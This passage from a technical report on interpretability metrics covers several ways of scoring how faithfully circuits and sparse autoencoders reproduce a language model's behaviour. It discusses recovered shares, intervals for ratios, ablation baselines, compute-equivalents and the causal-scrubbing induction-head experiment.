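- *Exclude them.* This narrows the claim to prompts on which the model has a clear preference. The researcher should set the threshold in advance, apply it only to the denominator, and report how many prompts it removes. A rule that looks at the share itself would remove the circuit's worst failures.
- *Limit each share to between 0% and 100%.* This stops any one prompt from dominating, but it treats overshooting as success. In the table, the average becomes 88%. For the circuit that recovers 200% and 0%, it becomes 50%.
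- *Report the median.* A few extreme values hardly affect it, but it gives no indication of how bad they are, so the range of the middle half of the shares should accompany it.
- *Report the ratio of means and the distribution of absolute gaps.* This keeps every prompt without dividing by any of the small denominators, and is usually the best option.

### Intervals for a recovered share

A percentage from 100 prompts only estimates the percentage for all the prompts the researcher might have used. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains why the usual formulas for the uncertainty of an average can fail here. If the denominator follows a normal distribution, the ratio has no true mean or variance, because denominators close to zero make extreme ratios too common. If the numerator and denominator are independent and both normal with mean zero, the average of a million ratios is no more informative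 than a single ratio. Adding prompts may therefore fail to stabilise a mean of ratios, but it does help a ratio of means, because it makes the average denominator more precise.

The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by drawing new datasets from the existing one. For a ratio of means, it works as follows:

1. For each prompt, record the numerator and the denominator of the recovered share.
2. Draw as many prompts as the dataset contains, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Keep each prompt's numerator and denominator together.
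3. Divide the sum of the numerators by the sum of the denominators.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Keeping the pairs together matters because the numerator and denominator usually rise and fall together. A prompt that is easy for the model tends to be easy for the circuit. Suppose 100 prompts give an average numerator of 3.0 and an average denominator of 3.5, so the share is 86%. Each has a standard deviation of 1.5, and their correlation is 0.8. An approximate formula that Franz gives for the same problem yields a 95% interval of 81% to 91%. If the researcher resampled the numerators and denominators separately, the correlation would disappear and the interval would widen to between 75% and 97%.

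Before trusting the interval, the researcher should check that the average denominator is clearly different from zero. If it is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.15, its 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.5. Because this range includes zero, a correct interval for the share has no upper or lower limit. The ordinary bootstrap always gives finite limits, so its interval can be far too narrow in such cases.

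Fieller's method, which Franz recommends as the standard solution, can give unlimited intervals. It tests every candidate share ρ by calculating the numerator minus ρ times the denominator for each prompt. If ρ is the true share, these differences should average zero apart from sampling error, so the interval contains every ρ for which the average is not significantly different from zero. A special version of the bootstrap resamples this test instead of the ratio, and can also give unlimited intervals. When the interval is unlimited, we can learn little or nothing about the share from the data at that level of confidence, and it is better to report the absolute gap. Franz warns against keeping only the ratios with finite intervals, because the published intervals would then contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level.

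Resampling prompts assumes that they are independent. The prompts for the name task come from only 15 templates, so the interval describes new sentences built from the same templates. A researcher who wants to generalise to other sentence structures should resample whole templates. The interval also treats the circuit as fixed. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) distinguishes two further sources of instability. A discovery method may find a different circuit when given a new sample of prompts, or when the researcher changes the corrupted prompts or the method's settings. To include the first source, the researcher has to repeat the discovery on each new sample and score the resulting circuits on other prompts. To include the second, the researcher has to repeat the whole analysis with different settings, as Miller and colleagues did for ablations.

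### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers often use faithfulness to choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether a higher score identifies the better circuit. They used four tasks with published circuits: the name task, comparing years, Python documentation, and completing acronyms. All but the documentation task use GPT-2 small.

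They ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task, with a different set of 100 prompts each time. Every circuit they extracted was the same size as the published one (963 connections for the name task), so that none could score higher just by being larger. They then removed duplicates and compared every pair of circuits that the same method had found for the same task.

Each circuit received two scores. Faithfulness was the average KL divergence from the intact model on 100 validation prompts, where lower is better. Behaviour was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on 100 other prompts, even when that answer was wrong. For the comparison of years, it was how often the circuit chose a later year. The behaviour test always used resample ablation, with replacements from three other prompts. A pair of circuits counted as misranked if the one with the better faithfulness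 score had the worse behaviour score.

The table gives the percentage of pairs that were misranked under each ablation used for the faithfulness score.

| Discovery method | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| Attribution with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| Removing connections one at a time | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Training a mask over the connections | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

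Even when both scores used resampling, KL divergence ranked the behaviourally worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Logit difference and the difference in probabilities gave similar overall rates. Converting the circuits' average KL divergences into recovered shares wouldn't change their ranking, even with a better denominator, because all the circuits for a task share the same reference scores.

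Most of these misrankings involve small differences in behaviour, however. Under resampling, the median loss was 0.67 percentage points of agreement. On a task with one answer per prompt, each circuit gives 300 answers in the behaviour test, so the median loss is two answers. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs lost 5 points or more. Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference in behaviour, and many of the smaller differences might well reverse on another 100 prompts. The pairs also overlap, since 30 circuits make 435 pairs, so the percentages describe these collections of circuits and don't estimate how often faithfulness fails in general.

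The mistakes were more serious in a second experiment, which made circuits by replacing some of the published circuit's components. For the comparison of years, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of the pairs with resampling and 53.4% with zero ablation, where the average loss was about 26 points. Choosing circuits by their scores is therefore riskier under zero ablation than under resampling.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to "context distortion". Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, and one circuit may perform better than another on the altered inputs for reasons unrelated to how the intact model works. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits, from both these tasks and a set of partly artificial models, that faithfulness had misranked on both sets of prompts. They then restored some of the intact model's signals outside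 the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking on both the validation and held-out prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

This is good evidence that the replaced signals affect the ranking, but the search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, and the largest restorations covered 80% of the eligible groups. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the restored signals may also supply information the circuit could not have computed, so the procedure is a diagnostic and not a better way to score circuits.

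Their standard of behaviour also has limits. It relies on resample ablation, so it too is subject to context distortion, and a circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism. For the name task, they used only prompts that mention the right name first, the kind on which Miller and colleagues' scores were lower. The published documentation circuit had originally seemed as accurate as the full model, but it matched the model's answers on only 34% of the held-out prompts when Geng and colleagues tested it connection by connection.

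## Measuring the damage when a reconstruction replaces activations

A circuit leaves some components out. An SAE leaves every component in place but rewrites the activation at one point in the model, so the test is how well the model works with the rewritten version. It has five steps:

1. Choose a site, such as the output of one layer's MLP, and some text from outside the SAE's training data.
2. Run the model as far as the site and record the activation x at each token.
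3. Pass x through the SAE to get the reconstruction. The SAE's encoder gives each learned direction, or feature, a strength, which is zero for nearly all of them. Its decoder adds up the active features in proportion to their strengths, along with a fixed vector called the bias.
4. Overwrite x with the reconstruction at every token, let the later layers run as usual, and average the loss over the text.
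5. Do the same with x unchanged, and again with zeros in place of x.

The three losses give the loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with the SAE − intact loss) / (loss with zeros − intact loss).

The score means little unless it is reported with the average number of features active per token. Bushnaq points out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of posts on interpretability, that perfect reconstruction is trivial if any number of features can be active, because the model's own neurons can serve as the features.

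### Zeroing the residual stream

The convention of counting replacement with zeros as 0% recovery comes from *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2023 paper on SAEs. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, adopted it in 2024. This is the conference version of the Google DeepMind paper that introduced Gated SAEs. Ordinary SAE training keeps the number of active features low by penalising their strengths, which makes the SAE underestimate those strengths. A Gated SAE selects the active features separately from estimating their strengths, and the penalty applies only to the selection. The paper compares the two designs on MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream.

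Its tables list the losses behind each percentage. Intact Gemma-7B, Google's 7-billion-parameter model, had a loss of 2.5426 nats. The table below shows three Gated SAEs at layer 20, each with between 22 and 30 active features per token.

| Site | Loss with zeros (nats) | Denominator (nats) | Loss with the SAE (nats) | Absolute gap (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 19.589 | 17.047 | 2.778 | 0.235 | 98.6% |
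| MLP output | 2.688 | 0.146 | 2.560 | 0.018 | 87.8% |
| Attention output | 2.573 | 0.030 | 2.546 | 0.004 | 88.2% |

The residual-stream SAE has the best percentage but does by far the most damage. Its gap is 13 times that of the MLP SAE. It also does more damage than deleting the whole MLP, which raises the loss by 0.146 nats.

The denominators explain the mismatch. At any layer, the residual stream holds everything that the earlier layers have passed on. Zeroing it at every token cuts the later layers off from the text, so the model's predictions no longer depend on what the text says. Zeroing an MLP or attention output removes only one contribution to the stream, so the rest still gets through and the loss hardly rises.

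Zeroing the residual stream can give a weaker reference than guessing uniformly. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a uniform guess has a loss of about 12.5 nats. Zeroing the stream at layer 27, the last layer, gave exactly that loss, because every token then gets the same logit. At layers 6, 13 and 20, the remaining layers turned the zeros into confident wrong predictions, with losses of 16.2, 30.4 and 19.6 nats. At layer 13, a reconstruction that left the model guessing uniformly would still score (30.4 − 12.5) / (30.4 − 2.5), or 64%.

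These differences make it risky to compare percentages even between layers of the same residual stream. A Gated SAE at layer 6 had a gap of 0.30 nats and a score of 97.8%, while another at layer 13 had a gap of 0.47 nats and a score of 98.3%. The second did more damage but scored higher because zeroing layer 13 is more destructive than zeroing layer 6.

### The dispute over the lower reference

When *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* first came out, a commenter called leogao, who worked on similar methods at OpenAI, questioned its use of zero ablation as the lower reference. Zero ablation had completely destroyed the loss in leogao's experiments, so it wasn't clear that recovering 90% meant much. The commenter wrote that GPT-2 would probably recover 90% of GPT-4's loss on this measure, although GPT-2 explains only a tiny fraction of what GPT-4 can do.

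This was a thought experiment, but the arithmetic is plausible. Suppose that on some text GPT-4 had a loss of 2 nats, GPT-2 had a loss of 3.1, and the lower reference had a loss of 13. GPT-2 would recover (13 − 3.1) / (13 − 2), or 90%. Most of the 11-nat gap between the lower reference and GPT-4 comes from things that even a weak language model knows, such as which words are common and how sentences fit together. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-2 is almost entirely in the last 10%.

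Two co-authors replied, and neither defended zero ablation as the best choice. Arthur Conmy said that they had used it mostly for continuity with Anthropic's work, and that it was easier to explain than mean ablation, which requires specifying where the mean comes from. Neel Nanda called zero ablation "pretty sketchy" and preferred mean ablation, especially for the residual stream, where zeros do so much damage. But he agreed that leogao's objection also applies to mean ablation. Replacing the residual stream with its average leaves very little information about the text, so a good score against that baseline is still fairly easy to get.

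The paper's appendix gives another reason to prefer the mean. As an SAE's features become less active, its output approaches the bias, which is a constant. With mean ablation as the lower reference, the score would then approach zero, as it should for an SAE that conveys nothing about the input, but it approaches some positive number with zero ablation. One ordinary SAE for the layer 6 MLP averaged only 0.2 active features per token, so its reconstruction was just the bias on most tokens, yet it still recovered 42%.

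The paper doesn't report the loss under mean ablation, but the loss with this nearly constant reconstruction, 2.677 nats, can stand in for it. The table shows recalculated scores for two Gated SAEs at the same site.

| Active features per token | Loss (nats) | Share over zeros | Share over a near-constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2.604 | 74% | 54% |
| 45.2 | 2.568 | 89% | 81% |

Nanda also replied that the choice doesn't affect the paper's conclusions. The paper compares Gated SAEs with ordinary ones, and changing the lower reference only rescales the scores. Two SAEs at the same site in the same model share both references, so the change doesn't affect which one scores higher. Rajamanoharan and colleagues likewise say in the appendix that, with a different lower reference, their graphs would look identical except for the numbers on the vertical axis.

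This is right as long as the denominator stays positive, but layer 27's attention output may be an exception. There, an ordinary SAE with almost no active features (0.0 per token after rounding) lowered the loss from 2.543 to 2.429 nats, recovering 121%. At least on this text, the model did better with a near-constant vector than with the layer's real output. Replacing the output with zeros raised the loss to 3.082 nats, so the harm came from removing the constant part of the output. If replacing the output with its mean gave the same loss as this SAE, the denominator under mean ablation would be about −0.11 nats, and the order of the SAEs would reverse. The highest-scoring SAE at this site would fall from 127% to −28%, while one that almost exactly matched the intact model's loss would score 98% instead of 100.4%.

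The reply also doesn't cover comparisons between sites, as the layer 20 results show, or readers who take 98.6% as a measure of how good the SAE is. The appendix suggests that the raw rise in loss may be more informative for comparing sites. The team's next paper, on another SAE design called JumpReLU, reports the raw rise instead of loss recovered. After leogao's comment, the researchers also added all the losses to the Gated SAE paper so that readers could choose their own scale.

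Later work has not settled on one convention. Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey recommends a normalised score called "loss recovery" and lets the researcher choose zeros, the mean, or random noise with the same statistics as the layer's activations as the lower reference. Two teams could therefore follow the survey's definition, test the same SAE and report 89% and 81%, as in the second row of the table above, so the percentage has to be reported with the name of the ablation.

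The survey applies the same formula to cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder is a sparse network that predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it replaces the MLP's computation as well as its result. A cross-layer transcoder also predicts the outputs of later MLPs. If a transcoder replaces a single MLP, the denominator of its score is the small increase in loss from ablating that MLP's output, so comparing the score with that of a residual-stream SAE would be unfair. If a cross-layer transcoder replaces every MLP at once, the denominator is the increase in loss from ablating them all. Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights, rather than its activations, into parts. A researcher can measure the loss of a model that runs with only some of the parts, but also has to decide which loss counts as 0%.

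### Converting the loss into training compute

Leogao suggested a different scale, the "compute efficiency hit". Conmy took this to mean how much less compute it would take to train a model from scratch to the same loss as the original model with the SAE in place. Expressed as a fraction of the original model's training compute, this is the compute-equivalent.

Bushnaq argues that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 nats is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, yet almost all SAE papers report losses on a linear scale. Language models learn the easy regularities early in training and need ever more compute for each further improvement, so a small rise in a good model's loss can undo most of its training. An SAE might miss half or even 90% of a model's features and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a nat. Bushnaq considers loss recovered worse than the raw loss because it doesn't show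 the intact model's loss or the lower reference, and papers don't always report them.

The conversion requires a scaling curve, which describes how loss falls as training compute increases. Researchers usually fit a curve of the form

L(C) = F + A(C/C₀)^(−α),

where C is the compute, C₀ is the amount used to train the original model, and F is the floor that the loss approaches with unlimited compute. At C₀ the loss is F + A, which has to equal the intact model's loss, U. Setting L(C) equal to the loss with the explanation, E, and solving for C gives

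compute-equivalent = C/C₀ = [(E − F) / (U − F)]^(−1/α).

In an invented example, loss follows the curve L = 1.5 + 0.5(C/C₀)^(−0.15), where C is training compute and C₀ is the compute used to train the intact model. The intact model has a loss of 2.0 nats, and inserting an SAE raises it to 2.1. At that loss, (C/C₀)^(−0.15) is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, so C/C₀ is 1.2^(−6.67), or about 0.30. The model with the SAE has the same loss as one trained with 30% of the compute. If a loss of 13 nats counts as 0% recovery and the intact model's loss as 100%, the same SAE recovers 99%.

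If the curve is instead L = 1.0 + 1.0(C/C₀)^(−0.15), the intact model's loss is still 2.0 nats and the exponent is the same, but the floor is lower. The ratio is therefore 1.1/1.0, and the compute-equivalent rises to 53%. The table compares the two curves for several values of the loss.

| Loss with the SAE (nats) | Loss recovered (13-nat reference) | Compute-equivalent, floor of 1.5 | Compute-equivalent, floor of 1.0 |
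|---|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | 99.9% | 88% | 94% |
| 2.05 | 99.5% | 53% | 72% |
| 2.1 | 99.1% | 30% | 53% |
| 2.2 | 98.2% | 11% | 30% |
| 2.5 | 95.5% | 1.0% | 6.7% |
| 3.0 | 90.9% | 0.07% | 1.0% |

On either curve, scores between 95% and 99.9% can correspond to anything from a slightly worse model to one with less than a tenth of the original compute. The loss of 3.0 nats in the last row is the report's running example, where 91% recovered corresponds to 1% of the compute or less.

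A compute-equivalent also has a denominator. The ratio in brackets equals 1 + (E − U) / (U − F), so the formula divides the absolute gap by the distance between the intact model's loss and the floor, which is the loss that more compute could still remove. That distance is 0.5 nats on the first curve and 1.0 on the second, whereas the denominator for loss recovered is 11 nats. A compute-equivalent doesn't need the lower reference, but the researcher has to estimate a floor that no model has reached.

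The second curve gives the expected result for Bushnaq's comparison of two half-nat rises. Going from 1.5 to 2.0 nats doubles the distance from the floor and leaves 1% of the compute, while going from 4.5 to 5.0 nats increases that distance by a seventh and leaves 41%.

### The GPT-4 result

The best compute-equivalent that Bushnaq knew of was about 10%, for an SAE with 16 million features that OpenAI had trained on GPT-4 in 2024. He guessed that most other SAEs would score between 1% and 10%, or lower, and said he would be surprised if any had reached 50% except on a model too small to have much performance to lose. These estimates used published scaling curves for models trained with the best balance between size and data, and assumed an SAE at only one layer. Studying circuits of SAE features requires SAEs at several layers at once, which may do more damage.

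On the two invented curves, a compute-equivalent of 10% corresponds to a rise of 0.21 or 0.41 nats. Measured against 13 nats, those rises would count as 98% and 96% recovery. GPT-4's real curve is different, but the example shows how an SAE could look nearly perfect on one scale and poor on the other.

The 10% figure is now old and comes from one SAE on one model, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the method's current limit. Most later papers can't be used to update it because they report a rise in loss or a recovered share without the scaling curve. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, reports the same rise in loss for GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B, which could correspond to very different amounts of compute in the two models.

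### Objections to compute-equivalents

Conmy's main objection was that a compute-equivalent requires facts about smaller models, whereas a researcher can calculate loss recovered from the SAE and the model alone. He saw the compute-equivalent as a useful but more demanding alternative, not a replacement. Leogao answered that smaller models take little compute compared with the large one, and that many model series already include them. Pythia, for example, is a public series of models of many sizes trained on the same data. Its models all saw the same number of tokens, so they suit a variant that Bushnaq proposes, which estimates how many parameters a model would need to reach the degraded loss with the training data held constant.

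Getting the curve right is harder. Nanda thought compute-equivalents would be nice to have but "a pain to get the scaling laws precise enough", and someone in the discussion of Bushnaq's post said much the same. EleutherAI's *Generating text using NL to simulate activations* tried to replace a layer of Gemma 2 9B with activations predicted from written descriptions of SAE features, which badly degraded the model. EleutherAI could only guess at the compute-equivalent because it didn't have the model's loss curves.

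The result is sensitive to each part of the curve. In the example with a loss of 2.1 nats, changing the floor moved the answer from 30% to 53%. With the floor kept at 1.5, lowering the exponent from 0.15 to 0.10 reduces the answer to 16%, and raising it to 0.20 increases the answer to 40%. Borrowing a curve is particularly risky because the floor depends on the text and the tokenizer. But measuring the losses of a few smaller models can rule out many candidate curves. With a tenth of the compute, the first invented curve predicts a loss of 2.21 nats and the second predicts 2.41, a difference that is easy to measure. If the researcher can't narrow the curve down, it is more honest to report a range of compute-equivalents than a single figure.

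Conmy also objected that compute-equivalents don't transfer well between insertion sites, because an SAE at an attention layer affects the loss less than one in the residual stream. Leogao replied that any reconstruction-based measure has this problem, since some parts of a model contain more important information than others. Conmy then withdrew the objection in an edit, noting that one could always rescale the compute-equivalent to get a "compute efficiency recovered".

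That would solve the problem but bring back the choice of lower reference. Without rescaling, a compute-equivalent is a poor measure of how well an SAE captures an unimportant layer. Deleting the attention output at layer 20 of Gemma-7B raises the loss by only 0.030 nats. On the first invented curve, that increase corresponds to 68% of the compute, so an SAE that output only zeros there would score 68%, while its loss recovered would be 0%. A claim about what one layer contributes needs a denominator based on that layer, just as a claim about one attention head needs one based on that head. The compute-equivalent suits claims about how good the model is after the replacement.

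Even for that claim, it describes only the average loss. A large model with an SAE inserted and a small model trained from scratch can have the same loss but fail on different things. One reply to Bushnaq suggested measuring the drop in each category of exam questions in MMLU, and another recommended talking to the degraded model to see how it had become worse. Someone else thought SAEs could be useful tools despite a large loss of effective compute, and that researchers should judge them more by how they help with particular tasks.

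KL divergence has the same problem. According to one of the replies, the same divergence probably means that far more of the internal structure is missing in GPT-4 than in GPT-2, because 5% of GPT-4's circuits might be enough to get many common predictions roughly right. If this guess about large models is correct, loss or divergence on ordinary text is a poor measure of how many mechanisms an SAE has captured. Similarly, a compute-equivalent of 10% doesn't mean that the SAE has captured 10% of the model's features, because the scaling curve doesn't measure features.

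### Variance explained

Researchers can also score an SAE without running the rest of the model, by comparing its reconstruction x̂ with the original activation x:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where x̄ is the average activation. This is the R-squared of the reconstruction, a recovered share with squared distance as the metric.

An SAE that always outputs the average activation scores 0% on variance explained, and also on loss recovered if the lower reference is mean ablation. If the lower reference is zero ablation, an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0% on loss recovered, but its variance explained is negative whenever the average activation isn't zero.

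The two measures can disagree even if their starting points match, because variance explained weights errors in all directions equally, while the later layers of the model may depend heavily on some directions and not at all on others. Suppose an activation varies along two directions, with a variance of 99 along the first and 1 along the second, and the later layers use only the second. A reconstruction that keeps the first direction and replaces the second with its average explains 99% of the variance but recovers none of the loss, while one that keeps the second and averages the first explains 1% of the variance and recovers all of the loss.

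*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a blog post, compares the two kinds of score on 36 small SAEs, covering two Pythia models, three depths and six limits on the number of active features. It also calculates how many directions the activations effectively occupy, with a formula known as the participation ratio:

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where each λᵢ is the variance along one of the activation's independent directions. In the example with variances of 99 and 1, the ratio is 10,000 / 9,802, or 1.02, so the activation is close to one-dimensional. If both variances were 50, the ratio would be 2. A low value warns that an SAE can explain most of the variance by getting a few directions right.

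SAE errors also do more damage than their size suggests. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* reports that SAE reconstructions raised the loss and KL divergence about 2 to 4.5 times as much as random points at the same distance from the original activation. Two reconstructions can therefore explain the same share of the variance but differ several-fold in the damage they do.

EleutherAI's experiment shows a similar gap between feature-level accuracy and the quality of the model's output. Predictions made from the written descriptions correctly identified 90% of the inactive features, but coherent text would have required closer to 99.9% if every feature had to be predicted this way, because nearly all features are inactive. If an SAE had 16,000 features and 50 were active on a given token, 90% accuracy on the rest would switch on about 1,600 features by mistake, and 99.9%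 would switch on 16. A rule that called every feature inactive would do better on this measure, scoring 100% without using the descriptions.

Variance explained takes little compute to measure and suits a claim that the SAE describes the activations well. To support a claim that the SAE preserves what the model uses, the researcher has to insert the reconstruction and measure the loss. The researcher should first report the rise in loss in nats, alongside the intact model's loss, because readers can derive the other scales from these two numbers once they have a lower reference or a scaling curve. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting both the loss and the variance, but caution that SAEs with better reconstructions at the same number of active features don't reliably do better in practical uses.

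## Comparing relative and absolute improvements

Researchers rarely stop at their first explanation. They revise it, test it again and report how much better the new version does. Suppose that a revision of the explanation in the running example lowers the loss from 3 nats to 2.5, while the intact model's loss is still 2. With a lower reference of 13 nats, there are four ways to state the improvement:

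- The loss fell by 0.5 nats.
- The recovered share rose by 4.5 percentage points, from 90.9% to 95.5%.
- The new share is 1.05 times the old one.
- The revision removed 50% of the remainder, which fell from 9.1% to 4.5%.

All four are correct, but "5% better" sounds like a much smaller advance than "half of the remaining error".

### What each form depends on

Let E₁ be the loss with the old explanation and E₂ the loss with the new one. As before, L is the lower reference and U the upper reference. The remainder is the absolute gap divided by the denominator, so the ratio of the new remainder to the old one is

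[(E₂ − U) / (L − U)] / [(E₁ − U) / (L − U)] = (E₂ − U) / (E₁ − U).

When one remainder is divided by the other, the denominator cancels, and the lower reference drops out because it appears nowhere else. The result is the ratio of the absolute gaps, and one minus this ratio is the fraction of the remainder removed. The denominator also cancels from the ratio of the recovered shares, but the lower reference remains in both numerators and the upper reference drops out.

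| Form | Formula | References it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the metric's units | E₁ − E₂ | Neither |
| Percentage points | (E₁ − E₂) / (L − U) | Both |
| Ratio of shares | (L − E₂) / (L − E₁) | Lower only |
| Fraction of the remainder removed | (E₁ − E₂) / (E₁ − U) | Upper only |

The next table applies these formulas to the same half-nat improvement with three lower references.

| Lower reference (nats) | Old share | New share | Percentage points | Ratio of shares | Remainder removed |
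|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 95% | 4.5 | 1.05 | 50% |
| 7 | 80% | 90% | 10 | 1.13 | 50% |
| 3.5 | 33% | 67% | 33 | 2.00 | 50% |

A researcher who used the lowest of these references could truthfully write that the revision doubled the share recovered, while the same revision adds a twentieth when measured against the highest.

The fraction of the remainder removed is just as sensitive to the upper reference. If the upper reference were the best score the data allow, which was 1.5 nats in the earlier example, the gaps would be 1.5 and 1 nat, and the revision would remove 33% of the remainder. If it were a perfect score of zero, the revision would remove 17%. With a lower reference of 13 nats, the ratio of shares would be 1.05 in both cases.

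The same algebra applies to other relative measures. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring a result's sensitivity to a method's settings by dividing the range of its scores by their average. For recovered shares, this equals the range of the losses divided by the difference between the lower reference and the average loss. If two settings gave losses of 3 and 2.5 nats, the sensitivity would be 5% with a lower reference of 13 nats and 67% with one of 3.5 nats. A weak lower reference therefore makes a result look more robust as well as more complete.

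### Conditions for the cancellation

The lower reference cancels only if the researcher tests both explanations on the same data and against the same upper reference. Otherwise the gap might shrink because the new text is easier to predict.

The losses E₁ and E₂ also have to stay the same when the lower reference changes. They do for two SAEs at the same site, but usually not for two circuits, because a different ablation changes both circuits' losses and may therefore change the fraction removed.

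The cancellation holds for shares calculated from average losses, but it can fail for an average of separate shares. Suppose a dataset has two prompts, with denominators of 1 and 10 nats. The old explanation leaves gaps of 0.5 and 2 nats, and the new one leaves gaps of 0.25 and 2 nats. The average gap falls from 1.25 to 1.125 nats, a reduction of 10%. If each gap is first divided by its own denominator, the average remainder falls from 35% to 22.5%, a reduction of 36%, because the small denominator magnifies the change on the first prompt. If a different lower reference gave both prompts a denominator of 10 nats, both methods would give a reduction of 10%.

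Even when all these conditions hold, the fraction of the gap removed becomes unreliable as the gaps approach zero. A revision that cuts a gap from 0.004 nats to 0.001 removes 75% of it, a larger fraction than the half-nat improvement above removed, but changes the model's loss by only 0.003 nats. Sampling error alone might produce a difference that small.

The old gap is the denominator of this fraction, so the unlimited intervals that Franz describes can occur here too. If the old gap is 0.004 nats with a standard error of 0.003, it is not significantly different from zero at the 95% level, and the researcher should report the change in nats instead of the fraction.

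A different problem arises when an explanation outperforms the intact model. Moving from a gap of 0.1 nats to one of −0.1 nats counts as removing 200% of the remaining gap, although the average loss is still just as far from the intact model's. Comparing the gaps' absolute values gives 0%, which is more sensible.

### The induction-head experiment

In 2022, Redwood Research used causal scrubbing to revise an explanation of induction heads several times, which makes the experiment a good test of the four forms. The model had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. The researchers used attention patterns to identify two induction heads in the second layer (1.5 and 1.6) and a head in the first layer (0.0) that mostly attends to the previous token.

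An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position so far, then copies a value from the positions where the two match best. Suppose a text has mentioned "Dursley", tokenized as "D", "urs" and "ley", and has now reached "Mrs. Durs". On the standard account, the query carries the current token, "urs". The key at the earlier "ley" also carries "urs", because the previous-token head copied it there from the position before. The two match, so the induction head copies the value at that position, "ley", and the model predicts "ley" next.

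The researchers measured loss only on predictions that followed certain tokens in OpenWebText. They chose tokens after which a simple copying rule does better, on average, than word-pair statistics, and kept every prediction after those tokens, whether or not copying gave the right answer. The intact model's loss on this set was 0.160 nats, and it rose to 0.213 when the researchers replaced both induction heads' outputs with those from an unrelated text. The difference, 0.053 nats, was the denominator for every percentage in the experiment. They paired each example with the same unrelated text throughout to reduce noise in comparisons between hypotheses.

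The experiment therefore doesn't use the shuffled-label reference from the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*. The researchers tested these hypotheses:

1. *Standard account.* Queries and values come directly from the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token by itself. Keys come only from the previous-token head, which looks only at the previous token.
2. *Average attention.* The induction heads also use the outputs of the other first-layer heads, but only through where those heads attend on average. Many of them attend heavily to the current token, which changes its representation in a predictable way.
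3. *Three tokens.* Queries and keys can also draw on the last three tokens, so that a longer match counts for more.
4. *Four heads intact.* The previous-token head and three heads that attend to every copy of the current token run without any scrubbing when they supply queries and keys.
5. *More specific.* The three heads that attend to copies act as if they attended only to the current token, and the previous-token head goes back to its treatment under the three-token hypothesis.
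6. *Exceptions.* The previous-token head behaves differently in a few listed cases, such as after a quotation mark or "a".

The table compares each hypothesis with the one above it. The gaps are calculated from the rounded percentages.

| Hypothesis | Share | Gap (nats) | Percentage points | Ratio of shares | Remainder removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% | 0.034 | | | |
| Average attention | 62% | 0.020 | +27 | 1.77 | 41.5% |
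| Three tokens | 76% | 0.013 | +14 | 1.23 | 37% |
| Four heads intact | 91% | 0.005 | +15 | 1.20 | 62.5% |
| More specific | 86% | 0.007 | −5 | 0.95 | −56% |
| Exceptions | 89% | 0.006 | +3 | 1.03 | 21% |

The introduction to the experiment gives the result as 89%, the share for the last hypothesis. The final rise, from 86% to 89%, is described as an improvement of "3%", meaning 3 percentage points.

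The step from 35% to 62% is the largest in percentage points, in nats and as a ratio of shares. The step from 76% to 91% removes more of the share that was still unrecovered, 62.5% against 41.5%. The order of the two middle steps also depends on the measure, since the step from 62% to 76% has the larger ratio but the step from 76% to 91% gains more points.

A different lower reference would change most of these figures. If 0% were set at a loss 1 nat above the intact model's, the first four shares would be 96.6%, 98.0%, 98.7% and 99.5%. The steps between them would shrink to 1.4, 0.7 and 0.8 points, but would still remove 41.5%, 37% and 62.5% of the remainder.

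The step to 91% was not necessarily the greatest advance in understanding. The score was that high partly because the hypothesis was less specific and left four heads running as normal. The researchers were happy with the recovery but wanted a more specific hypothesis, and accepted a lower score to get one. The drop seems small when expressed as 5 points or less than 0.003 nats, but large when expressed as a 56% increase in the remainder. None of the four forms measures how specific a hypothesis is, so they are easiest to interpret when both versions are about equally specific.

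### Shares that don't add up

The researchers also scrubbed the queries, keys and values separately. The standard account recovered 51% for queries, 79% for keys and 90% for values, but only 35% when they scrubbed all three together.

The separate shares add up to 220%. They overlap because each test keeps the parts that the other two disturb. The separate remainders of 49%, 21% and 10% add up to 80%, which is more than the joint remainder of 65%. One likely reason is that a head that has already failed to find the right token loses little more if its value is also wrong.

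Multiplying the separate shares gives a much better prediction.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | Product | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 36% | 35% |
| Average attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 63% | 62% |
| Three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 77% | 76% |
| Four heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 92% | 91% |
| More specific | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
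| Exceptions | 97% | 94% | 97% | 88% | 89% |

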